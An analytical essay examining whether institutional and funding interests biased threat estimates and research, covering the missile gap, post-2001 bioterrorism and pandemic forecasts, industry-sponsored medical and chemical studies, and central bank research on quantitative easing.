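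The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) says the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and partly blames people who publicly compared estimated Soviet capabilities with planned American programs. The CIA had its own reputation to protect, but the criticism is fair, because comparing what one side might build with what the other has decided to build makes the gap look wider than it is.

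### How satellites settled the question

In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane whose targets included suspected ICBM sites. That ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. In August an American satellite returned the first usable photographs from orbit, and in December another photographed an ICBM site. Satellite pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground.

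Meanwhile, the CIA learned from other sources that the Soviets were testing a new missile. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was spying for the West, said the missile gap was a hoax. Photographs taken that summer showed two ICBM complexes. In September the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, which *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961) calls a "sharp downward revision". Four days later Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist who had promoted the missile gap, leaked the main finding. The Air Force still dissented, predicting that the Soviets would soon deploy missiles much faster.

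### Why every agency was too high

The agencies overestimated partly because they lacked information. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020) reports that American intelligence had missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period. But ignorance alone should produce estimates that are too low about as often as too high. The agencies all erred upward because they all assumed that the Soviets, who kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, would deploy it widely. The SS-6 was huge and couldn't be kept fueled for long, and the Soviets built few launchers while they developed a smaller missile.

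Some evidence cast doubt on this assumption. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated that a force of 500 ICBMs would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen a workforce anywhere near that size. In spring 1960 an interagency working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. The Air Force argued that American intelligence was missing the evidence. The Army, which had the better argument whatever its motives, replied in a footnote that dismissing such negative signs led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

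Soviet boasting made the mistake worse. In February 1959, Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June. His claims may have misled every agency, but they don't explain why the Air Force's forecast was so much higher than the Army's.

Worst-case planning also contributed to the missile gap. The earlier estimates had concentrated on what the Soviets could build rather than what they intended to. A military planner has good reason to prepare for more missiles than he expects, because having too few defenses could do far more harm than having too many. But the analyst may already have added a safety margin. If an analyst expects 100 missiles but reports 200 to be safe, and a planner doubles that, the country will prepare for 400. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief asked for separate figures for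 the largest force the Soviets could have and the force they probably had. That would have let planners see how much caution the estimate already contained.

### What the dissents say about budget interest

The Air Force had the clearest motive to exaggerate. It operated both the bombers that Soviet ICBMs threatened and the American ICBMs that would counter them. According to Gresham, a writer of popular military history, the head of its bomber command wanted about 10,000 of the new Minuteman missiles. The services competed for the same defense budget. In all three estimates, the Air Force had the highest figure for mid-1963, and the Army and Navy had the lowest.

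Parkinson and Potter write that the dissenting footnotes of August 1960 served the military services' short-term interests. But they were writing for the CIA, which had taken a side in the dispute and whose own forecast for mid-1963 was more than four times too high.

The pattern is only modest evidence that budgets influenced the estimates. Even if they had no influence, the Air Force would have a one in three chance of giving the highest estimate of the three services. The later estimates add little evidence, because the same agencies were largely repeating the same disagreement within 16 months.

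It is also not obvious that the Army and Navy wanted low numbers, since both could have used a large Soviet threat to ask for more money. The Gaither report recommended speeding up the Navy's Polaris submarine program, because the submarines would be hard for the Soviets to hit, and protecting bomber bases with weapons such as the Army's Nike-Hercules missiles. If all three services had given high figures, a critic could have blamed their budgets for that too.

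Agencies with no weapons budget to defend provide a better comparison, and one of them, the State Department, also gave high estimates. In August 1960 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 400 launchers by mid-1963, while the State Department expected a number between that and the Air Force's 700. In June 1961 the State Department's estimate was again above the majority's.

If the CIA's figure of 400 is what a disinterested agency would have concluded from the evidence, budget interest might explain why the Air Force's figure was 1.75 times as high, but not why the CIA's was 4.4 times the true number. By the same reasoning, the Army and Navy's interests may have lowered their forecast and made it more accurate.

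The dissents don't show whether Air Force officers believed their figures. The officers argued that the Soviets would seek military superiority, not just the ability to deter an attack. People who spent their careers preparing for a Soviet attack could easily have come to believe this. But the officers could also have inflated their figures to win funding, even though the estimates were secret, because the officials who read them helped to decide budgets. The Air Force also kept the details of its suspected launch sites from the committee responsible for missile intelligence until the chairman, himself an Air Force colonel, formally requested them. That looks like advocacy, though it could have been excessive secrecy.

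### When the forecasts became too low

Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, thought the missile gap had misled people about American estimates in general. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber forces with what the Soviets later deployed. The predictions came from annual statements by Secretaries of Defense between 1962 and 1971. The midpoint of the predicted range was too high in only two cases, and even the top of the range reached the true number in only nine.

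For ICBMs, the midpoint of the Secretary's predicted range averaged two thirds of the true total. This understates the error, because the Soviets had already built or started many of those launchers when he made his prediction. Beyond those, they built about three times as many as he expected. Wohlstetter also pointed out that during the missile gap itself, the United States had underestimated the Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Europe by roughly as much as it overestimated the ICBMs.

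Wohlstetter wanted to discredit the idea that American exaggeration was driving an arms race, so he had a reason to look for underestimates, but his figures held up well. Warnke (2019), in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, writes that his grandfather Paul C. Warnke, a former defense official and one of Wohlstetter's best-known critics, attacked the article's premise without disputing its scholarship. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* also says that the estimates of the 1960s did not account for how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile forces.

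The 51 predictions overlap, so they are far from 51 independent tests. They also don't show what the Air Force was saying. A Secretary of Defense has to refuse many of the services' requests, and may have less to gain from a frightening forecast than a general does. But the Secretary said the top of his range was higher than any figure in the intelligence estimates, so the agencies' forecasts were probably too low as well. The armed forces still had a financial interest in a large threat in the 1960s, but it did not keep the official forecasts high.

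Wohlstetter argues that public embarrassment over one mistake encouraged the opposite one. An analyst who has just been ridiculed for exaggerating has a professional reason to be cautious about the next warning. The missile gap had itself followed an underestimate, when the agencies expected the first Soviet ICBM tests to come later than they did.

In June 1961 the Air Force forecast that the Soviets would have 1,450 launchers by mid-1966. They had only about 570 in mid-1967, but an estimated 1,527 by October 1972, according to a declassified document posted by The Black Vault. The forecast was close to the 1972 number but about six years too early. This doesn't prove that the Air Force understood Soviet aims in 1961, because the Soviets were partly responding to American missiles, which fear of a missile gap had encouraged the United States to build.

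### Choosing the estimators

In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts called Team B use its classified information to write a rival assessment of Soviet strategic aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group. The organizers deliberately chose people who were more pessimistic about the Soviet threat than the CIA's analysts, and Team B concluded that the CIA had been underestimating Soviet ambitions.

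Given Wohlstetter's figures, it was reasonable to ask whether the official estimates were too low. But this selection made a more pessimistic conclusion likely before anyone read the files. A third team, chosen for its optimism and given the same files, would have helped show how much the conclusions depended on who wrote them.

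## Bioterrorism and pandemic warnings after 2001

Bioterrorism forecasts are harder to check than estimates of Soviet missile numbers, which could eventually be compared with satellite images. A decade without an attack can mean that the danger was small, that prevention worked or that everyone was lucky.

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review of ten years' work at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a federal research agency. Coming just after the September 11 attacks, the letters set off a rapid rise in biodefense spending.

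| Fiscal year | Including more military programs ($ billion) | Civilian biodefense ($ billion) | Project BioShield's share ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.3 | | |
| 2002 | 5.0 | | |
| 2003 | 5.6 | | |
| 2004 | 7.2 | | 0.9 |
| 2005 | 9.5 | | 2.5 |
| 2006 | 6.7 | 5.8 | |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 5.5 | |
| 2008 | 6.5 (estimate) | 5.5 | |
| 2009 | 9.0 (request) | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| 2010 | | 5.7 | |
| 2011 | | 5.7 | |
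| 2012 | | 5.6 | |
| 2013 | | 5.9 (estimate) | |
| 2014 | | 6.7 (request) | 0.3 |

The broader series comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) and its update, *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008). The civilian series comes from Sell and Watson's *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (2013), which gives only a combined total for 2001 to 2005, $24.4 billion. Another analyst put civilian spending at $414 million in 2001 and about $7.6 billion in 2005, an eighteenfold rise.

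Sell and Watson counted $78.8 billion in funding over the 14 years, but about 82% of it went to programs that also had other purposes, such as preparing hospitals for disasters. The other $13.9 billion went to programs that dealt only with biological attacks.

Congress created Project BioShield in 2004, setting aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines for emergencies. The health department may use the money only against a danger that the Department of Homeland Security has declared a "material threat", as *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax* explains. A company selling an anthrax drug therefore needed an official finding that anthrax was a serious threat, though the finding didn't have to include a probability.

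### Who gained money and posts

Drug companies were among the main beneficiaries. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* counts more than $2 billion in contracts from the agency that manages these purchases, and 11 new products in the national stockpile. But the money was not guaranteed. The government awarded VaxGen the first large BioShield contract, worth $877.5 million, for a new anthrax vaccine, then canceled it in 2006 after delays.

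Universities also received money from NIAID, which paid for eight regional research centers and 11 high-security laboratories. State and local public health laboratories hired staff and bought equipment during what *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of such laboratories, calls a brief surge in spending.

The best-known appointment was Tara O'Toole's. She was a physician who ran a biosecurity center and had helped design exercises simulating biological attacks. In 2009 President Obama nominated her to lead research at the Department of Homeland Security. *America’s bioterror bugaboo*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, objected that the country already saw biological threats "where they simply don’t exist". Stephen Morse of Columbia University, who supported her, said the exercises had awakened a complacent country. One of them, Dark Winter, took place in June 2001, before the anthrax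 letters, so the money that followed the letters can't explain why she began to warn people, though it may have helped her career afterward.

### Three forecasts

Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005. He received 85 replies. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reported these estimates:

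| Type of attack | Five years: mean | Five years: median | Ten years: mean | Ten years: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Biological | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Chemical | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radiological | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

The nuclear question was about "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" anywhere in the world, by a government or by terrorists. The biological and chemical questions were about major terrorist attacks with "numerous fatalities". The radiological question was about an attack affecting a major portion of a city with a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material.

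Lugar listed the respondents' names but didn't attribute answers to them, so a respondent could not easily use a high estimate to win a job or a grant. The choice of respondents is a more plausible source of bias. Lugar chose experts he respected, many of whom had spent their careers on preventing the spread of weapons, and warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. Of the 84 who answered a question about spending on that work, 79% said their own country spent too little and none said too much. Lugar also had an interest, since he had co-founded the main American program for securing former Soviet weapons, and 27 respondents named it or one of its aims as the top priority.

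The figures became more alarming as they spread. The press release, reproduced in beSpacific's *Lugar Releases New Report on WMD Threats and Responses*, opened with the 29% mean for a nuclear attack rather than the 20% median. Fox News' *Study* put a 50% chance of an attack with weapons of mass destruction in its headline. That was Lugar's upper figure for an attack of any of the four types within five years. For ten years, he gave 70%. Combining the medians as if the attacks were independent gives almost the same results, 48% and 67%, but Lugar had warned that they weren't independent. If one group were likely to carry out several of the attacks, the combined risk would be lower.

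Later, a 2005 academic paper quoted by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) made a worse error, presenting the 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States when the question had covered the whole world.

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who answered Lugar's survey, had already written in his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism* that, without significant new preventive measures, terrorists would "more likely than not" explode a nuclear bomb somewhere within a decade. He lost a bet with colleagues, his $51 against their $49, that this would happen before the end of 2014.

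Allison (2018) says in *Nuclear Terrorism*, an article looking back at the book, that he added this forecast because reviewers of the manuscript told him policymakers would want to know how likely an attack was now. One said that most people in Washington respond to things that could happen "on their watch". The audience's demand therefore influenced his decision to give a short-term probability. That doesn't mean it raised the figure, and the bets are some evidence that he believed the figure.

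The third forecast came from the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress set up under two former senators, Bob Graham and Jim Talent. *World at Risk*, its December 2008 report, predicted that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". Allison was one of the commission's nine members.

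It wasn't clear what the forecast counted as a weapon of mass destruction. *Statement of Senator Bob Graham* included chemical and radiological weapons, while the Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee* used the same forecast to answer a question about nuclear or biological attacks only. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, Henry Sokolski, another commissioner, complained that the government estimate behind the forecast covered anything from an "extremely unlikely" nuclear attack to a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". Graham answered that the anthrax letters had killed only five people but cost billions of dollars. This is a good reason to worry about small attacks, but readers probably took "weapon of mass destruction" to mean something much larger.

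No nuclear or mass-casualty biological attack occurred in the periods these forecasts covered, and no dirty bomb went off in a city. Chemical weapons are harder to judge. Insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine in 2007, but the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths. In 2013 a man mailed ricin, a poison made from castor beans, to President Obama and a senator, but it harmed nobody. The ricin mailing could fit a loose reading of the commission's wording, but it was hardly the kind of attack the commission warned about.

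### How much a non-event tells us

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an attack within ten years at 50%, another puts it at 5%, and no attack happens. The first forecaster gave that outcome a 50% chance and the second gave it 95%, so the absence of an attack favors the lower forecast by about 1.9 to 1. Someone who initially trusted both forecasters equally should now think there is a 66% chance that the lower forecast is the better one.

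An attack would have told the listener much more:

| Higher forecast | No attack favors the 5% forecast by | An attack would favor the higher forecast by |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 29% | 1.3 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 40% | 1.6 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Even someone who had said the risk was zero would gain only a 2 to 1 advantage over someone who had said 50%. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on weapons policy, was therefore mistaken to suggest that Lugar's five-year estimates could be valid only if 2010 turned out very badly. The median expert had put the chance of each type of attack at between 10% and 25%, so by those estimates each would probably not happen. The four respondents who had said a nuclear attack within ten years was certain were wrong.

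Allison makes the same point with a coin that has a 51% chance of landing heads. One tails is almost no evidence about whether the 51% was correct. In 2018 he forecast at least a 51% chance of nuclear terrorism before the end of 2024, and that attack didn't happen either. Two decades without an attack favor a skeptic who gave each a 5% chance by about 3.8 to 1, and five would favor the skeptic by about 27 to 1. Allison is right that disproving his estimate would take a very long time, but listeners can start to trust a forecast less before it is disproved.

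The three forecasts shouldn't count as three separate failures. They covered overlapping years, and Allison contributed to all of them.

### Whether prevention worked

Defenders of these warnings can argue that governments acted on them. Allison lists the campaign against al-Qaeda, the removal of bomb-usable material from more than a dozen countries, and 1,300 new radiation detectors at American ports. Both his 2004 forecast and the commission's would hold only if the world did not do enough.

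This reply greatly weakens the evidence from a quiet decade. Suppose decisive prevention would have cut the risk from 50% to 10%, and there is an even chance that governments did enough. The chance of a quiet decade is 70%, so the skeptic's advantage shrinks from 1.9:1 to about 1.4:1. If governments certainly did enough, the advantage almost disappears, at 1.06:1.

But anyone who uses this reply has to argue that the condition was met. In its January 2010 follow-up, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated its forecast and gave the government a failing grade for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. Its members can't easily say that decisive action to improve rapid response prevented an attack, unless that action came after the follow-up.

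The reply also helps Allison less with the second decade. When he renewed his forecast in 2018, he had already weighed the preventive work against new dangers, such as North Korea's growing arsenal, and still put the probability at 51% or more.

Failed plots would be better evidence than the absence of an attack. If the risk of nuclear terrorism was 50% and prevention averted it, investigators should have found groups close to having a bomb. They caught smugglers with small amounts of bomb-usable material, but no public evidence shows that any group came close.

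Allison acknowledges that he "may have slipped from analysis to advocacy" on a subject he cares about. He says the choice between 51% and 15% isn't the central point, because either would justify inexpensive precautions. That is probably true, but it means he would see little harm in a high estimate that turned out to be wrong.

### The charge that officials exaggerated

In February 2002, Sidel, Gould and Cohen wrote in *Bioterrorism Preparedness* that government officials had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to support military and police agendas, to the detriment of public health.

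Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons expert at the University of Maryland, became the most persistent critic. The Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) quotes his charge that the risk had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated". According to Pearson, who reviewed one of Leitenberg's books, Senate majority leader Bill Frist called bioterrorism "the greatest existential threat we have in the world today" and wanted a research effort larger than the Manhattan Project.

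Leitenberg based his case largely on how rarely terrorists had tried to use biological weapons and how badly those attempts had gone. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but in 1993 it sprayed Tokyo with a harmless strain of anthrax, and its biological attacks killed nobody. In *Bioterrorism, hyped*, Leitenberg (2006) argued that a flu pandemic was the greater danger and that the government was spending most of its money on bioterrorism instead. William Clark, an immunologist, reached a similar conclusion in *Bioterror in Context*, published in Miller-McCune.

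This is good evidence that terrorists found biological weapons difficult, although better technology could make them easier. It doesn't support the word "deliberately", since many officials may have been sincerely frightened after the autumn of 2001. The US Army War College published his main report, so the government didn't shut out every critic.

### Microbiologists against the new money

In March 2005 more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter organized by Richard Ebright of Rutgers University and published in *Science*. The signers said that biodefense was diverting money and researchers from work that mattered more to public health. They compared grants awarded in 1996–2000 with those awarded between 2001 and January 2005. Grants mentioning the main bioweapons agents rose from 33 to 497. Grants on other disease-causing microbes fell from 627 to 457, and grants on harmless microbes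 that scientists use as models fell from 490 to 289.

NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) replied that the biodefense money was new, and that NIH would have had $1.5 billion less in 2003 without it. Between 2000 and 2005, NIAID's biodefense budget grew from $33 million to about $1.7 billion, and its budget for other research grew by 52%. The reply also objected that the letter it was answering covered only four of the 30 panels that reviewed grants on how bacteria work, and compared periods of different lengths.

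The last objection explains only part of the fall. When counted per year, grants on other disease-causing microbes fell by about 16% instead of 27%, and those on model microbes fell by about 32% instead of 41%. The missing panels are a more serious problem. By NIAID's own count, ordinary research grants kept rising until 2003, then fell from 3,478 to an expected 3,280 in 2005. NIAID blamed rising costs in a flat budget.

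Both sides had an interest in the money, and NIAID had the better data on its total. The letter is still useful evidence about incentives, because its hundreds of signers publicly criticized the priority given to biodefense, the fastest-growing source of money in their field. The money clearly changed which microbes scientists studied, but neither side asked whether it also changed how likely scientists thought an attack was.

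### The scientist the FBI blamed

Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, killed himself in July 2008 as the FBI was preparing to charge him with mailing the anthrax letters. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone. It suggested that he wanted to save the anthrax vaccine program he had devoted his career to, which had faced criticism and possible failure before the attacks.

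If this is right, a biodefense scientist created the emergency that brought his field a large increase in funding. The letters would also be weak evidence of what foreign terrorists could do, because he had years of training and access to a government laboratory.

But the case against Ivins never went to trial. Investigators genetically traced the spores to a flask he kept, and pointed to his unusual late nights in the laboratory before the mailings. However, more than 100 other people may have had access to spores from the flask, and some colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the powder unnoticed. In 2011 a National Research Council committee said the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. The FBI had also spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later paid about $5.8 million to settle a lawsuit.

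Ivins's motive is less certain than his identification as the attacker. He never confessed to trying to save his program, and a panel of psychiatrists and other experts who studied his medical records suggested several motives, including revenge and a need for recognition. Even if funding was also a motive, one crime by a troubled man isn't evidence that biodefense researchers generally exaggerate risks.

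### The 2009 influenza pandemic

A new strain of flu appeared in the spring of 2009, and WHO declared a pandemic on June 11. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths. A later study estimated that between about 150,000 and 575,000 people died in the first year, far fewer than the tens of millions who died in 1918. Meanwhile, governments bought large amounts of vaccine. France ordered 94 million doses, but fewer than one in ten of its people took the vaccine.

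In June 2010 the journalists Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the medical journal BMJ that experts who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines had done paid work for Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which made flu drugs. WHO had not published these ties. It also kept secret the names of the emergency committee that advised it during the pandemic, supposedly to protect members from outside pressure.

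WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, denied that commercial interests had influenced her decisions. An outside committee led by Harvey Fineberg, an American public health expert, reviewed WHO's conduct and reported in 2011. It found no evidence of wrongdoing and said critics had produced no direct evidence of commercial influence. But it criticized WHO for its secrecy and for failing to disclose advisers' interests promptly. WHO had appointed the reviewers, so they weren't fully independent.

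Cohen and Carter showed that advisers had a conflict of interest. That is compatible with what Fineberg's committee found, which was no proof that the conflict had changed a decision. Nobody could compare the guidance with what advisers without such a conflict would have written.

Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "pandemic". WHO's formal criteria depended on how widely a virus had spread, not how many people it killed, so the declaration was correct even for a mild disease. But until May 2009, a page on WHO's website said that a pandemic would cause enormous numbers of deaths, and many people understandably took the declaration as a prediction of mass death.

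### What COVID-19 changed

WHO estimated that COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The general warning that a severe pandemic could come soon now looks much more credible than it did after 2009. In September 2019, a board set up by WHO and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Both organizations could expect more money and influence if governments took pandemics seriously, which is close to REPPARE's complaint about them, but they were right about the kind of disaster to prepare for.

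The COVID-19 pandemic did not confirm the forecasts of bioterrorism. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus spread naturally from animals or escaped from a laboratory, but there is no good evidence that anyone released it deliberately. If anything, the pandemic supports the view of Leitenberg and Clark, who had thought natural pandemics more dangerous than terrorists.

It also makes the biodefense spending look less wasteful, because much of the money had more than one use. By 2005 NIAID's biodefense program was supporting research on the coronavirus that causes SARS, a close relative of the one behind COVID-19, and the agency that bought BioShield's drugs later helped pay for COVID-19 vaccines. Spending on the national stockpile is harder to defend. The New York Times reported in 2021 that nearly half of the stockpile's budget had gone to one company's anthrax vaccine for most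 of the previous decade. The stockpile had far too few masks when hospitals needed them in 2020.

COVID-19 is much less useful for judging estimates of existential catastrophe, such as Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. It killed about one person in 500 in its first two years, by WHO's figures.

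## The funding effect in medical and policy research

The influence of company money is easier to study in clinical trials than in WHO's flu guidance, because there are thousands of trials and most trial reports list the funder. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method, which is to collect the trials of one class of drugs, divide them by funder and count how often the results in each group favor the drug. Hundreds of such studies have appeared since the mid-1990s. Together, they show a funding effect, a tendency for results to favor the interests of whoever paid for the research.

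### How a sponsor can shape a result without fraud

According to Medical Xpress (2017), a sponsor can influence the framing of a study's question, its design, conduct and analysis, the choice of results to report, and the wording of the conclusions. Sponsors can influence a study in all these ways without anyone inventing data.

Funding can influence research through the choice of question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that Fabbri and colleagues examined research projects sponsored by the food industry and found that 40% focused on a lack of physical activity and 10% on highly processed foods. Even if every project was sound, someone who read them all would learn far more about inactivity than about food as a cause of obesity.

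Next, the sponsor chooses what to compare its product with. The same review cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. A new painkiller can work better than a placebo and still be worse than a rival already on sale.

A company can also choose which outcomes to measure. Lower blood pressure after three months is easier to show than fewer heart attacks after ten years, though patients care more about the heart attacks. Measuring many outcomes also makes a favorable result more likely. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one will is 22%, and the company can then present that outcome as the main result.

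Something similar may have happened with gabapentin, an epilepsy drug whose makers also promoted it for other conditions. Vedula and colleagues compared internal company documents with the published articles on 12 trials. For eight, the article defined the main outcome differently from the original plan, and readers could not have known this from the article alone.

Analysts also decide which patients to exclude and how to handle data from those who dropped out, and writers decide whether to call a small benefit "modest" or "promising". Finally, the sponsor may choose what to publish. If a company runs ten equally large trials of a drug that does nothing and publishes the five with the best results, a reviewer who pools those five will typically find a benefit almost large enough to be statistically significant.

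### The Cochrane review of drug and device studies

The main summary of this evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical research. It drew on 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials.

| What industry-funded studies had more or less often | Papers pooled | Ratio to other studies | 95% confidence interval |
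|---|---|---|---|
| Results showing that the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Favorable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

Blinding means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, then by the first ratio about 64 of every 100 industry-funded studies would. The evidence on harms is too limited to support any conclusion.

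Industry-funded studies did no worse on the standard checklist of methods, and their blinding was better. Checking only for sloppy methods would therefore miss the bias, which probably enters through choices the checklist doesn't cover, such as what a treatment is compared with.

Part of the difference has a more innocent explanation. Companies have good reason to pay for large trials mainly of drugs that did well in earlier tests, and those trials would succeed more often even if nobody influenced them. This explanation works less well for the last row of the table, which covers whether papers' conclusions matched their results. If they matched in 90 of every 100 independent papers, they would match in only about 75 of every 100 industry-funded ones, and testing more promising drugs would not explain that gap. Still, the review's statement that sponsorship "leads to" better results is stronger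 than such comparisons can justify.

The finding has been fairly stable. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* gives the ratio from the 2012 edition as 1.32, but reports that only five of 11 studies in surgery found an association. The search for papers for the 2017 edition ended in 2015. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues used the same search for a later journal version, which therefore adds no newer evidence.

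### Sponsors who want a product to look safe

Catastrophe estimates concern danger, so research on hazards is a closer comparison than research on whether drugs work. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California published a study of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with tobacco industry ties were "88 times more likely" than others to conclude that passive smoking was harmless.

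That wording badly overstates the result, because the 88 is a ratio of odds. By Barnes and Bero's counts, 29 of the 31 reviews with industry-affiliated authors (94%) concluded that passive smoking is harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Industry-affiliated authors were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. The difference is still very large, and few readers could have allowed for it, because three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them.

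Very few of the reviews used a systematic method, so their authors were largely free to choose which studies to discuss and how much weight to give them. The companies may also have hired scientists who already doubted the danger. In that case the difference would come from selection, with the industry paying for more articles by scientists who already held that view.

Funding source was closely linked to hazard findings in research on bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in hard plastic and the linings of food cans. In *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (2005), Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes counted 115 published animal studies of low doses. Of the 104 government-funded studies, 94 reported significant effects, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did.

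The two groups of studies also differed in other ways. Vom Saal and Hughes complained that many of the studies that found no significant effect used a strain of rat unsuited to research on estrogen, the hormone that BPA imitates. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* objects that regulators who declared BPA safe relied mainly on a few industry-funded studies, which followed formal rules for laboratory work. The Food and Drug Administration objected to the other side's research. According to *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health*, it dismissed seven of eight low-dose studies for reasons such as unclear methods, too few doses or too few replicates. If many of the government-funded studies were small, and journals preferred those that found an effect, their 90% success rate may also be too high.

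Vom Saal was also a party to the dispute he was measuring. In *Low-dose BPA*, a 2005 comment in a chemical industry magazine, he accused plastics manufacturers of copying the tobacco industry's strategy. But he and Hughes had a fair complaint about a Harvard Center for Risk Analysis review that the American Plastics Council had paid for. In *Bisphenol A* (2006), they pointed out that the review had found the evidence for low-dose effects very weak after considering only 19 studies. The review came out two and a half years after it was written, so some of the missing studies may have been too new to include.

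In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake of BPA by a factor of about 20,000. Germany's risk assessment agency disagreed and set a limit a thousand times higher, though still far below the old European one. Both decisions suggest that the industry-funded studies had been too reassuring.

### Central banks and their own policies

Policy researchers sometimes work for the institution whose policy they assess. Central banks, for example, employ many of the economists who study quantitative easing (QE), in which a central bank buys large amounts of bonds to lower long-term interest rates.

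*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) collected 54 studies of quantitative easing (QE) in the United States, Britain and the euro area. Of the 116 authors, 60% worked mainly for central banks. On average, the studies found that QE raised economic output by 1.57% at the peak of its effect. Papers written entirely by central bankers gave estimates 0.72 percentage points higher than papers written entirely by academics, after adjusting for the country studied and the number and experience of the authors. For the effect on prices, the gap was 1.28 points, compared with an average estimate of 1.42%. All the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic ones.

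Part of the difference could come from choices like those drug companies make. Central bankers were about 20 percentage points less likely to use the usual 95% confidence interval, and a narrower interval makes it easier to declare a result significant. That 20-point difference was not itself significant at the 95% level. Central bankers also tended to use a different type of economic model, but the gap in estimates remained when Fabo and colleagues compared papers that used the same type.

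The study also found that central bankers whose papers reported larger effects on output later had better careers. An increase of one standard deviation in the estimate was associated with an improvement of about 0.6 of a rank, a little over half the distance from Economist to Senior Economist. This result is based on only 33 cases, all people who recorded a new position within five years. The relationship was not significant when the analysis included authors without a new position, and estimates of the effect on prices were not significantly related to careers.

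Managers have the opportunity to influence research. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, nine said that management reviewed every draft paper before release, and eight said that the bank's board approved papers at least sometimes. Fabo and colleagues acknowledge that a good research director may review drafts simply to improve them.

The leaders of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, publicly opposed QE. Its researchers estimated an effect on output 0.88 points below the academics' average, while researchers at other central banks were above it. If this difference is more than chance, estimates depend on the employer's opinion of QE, and not just on whether the employer is a central bank. But only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output.

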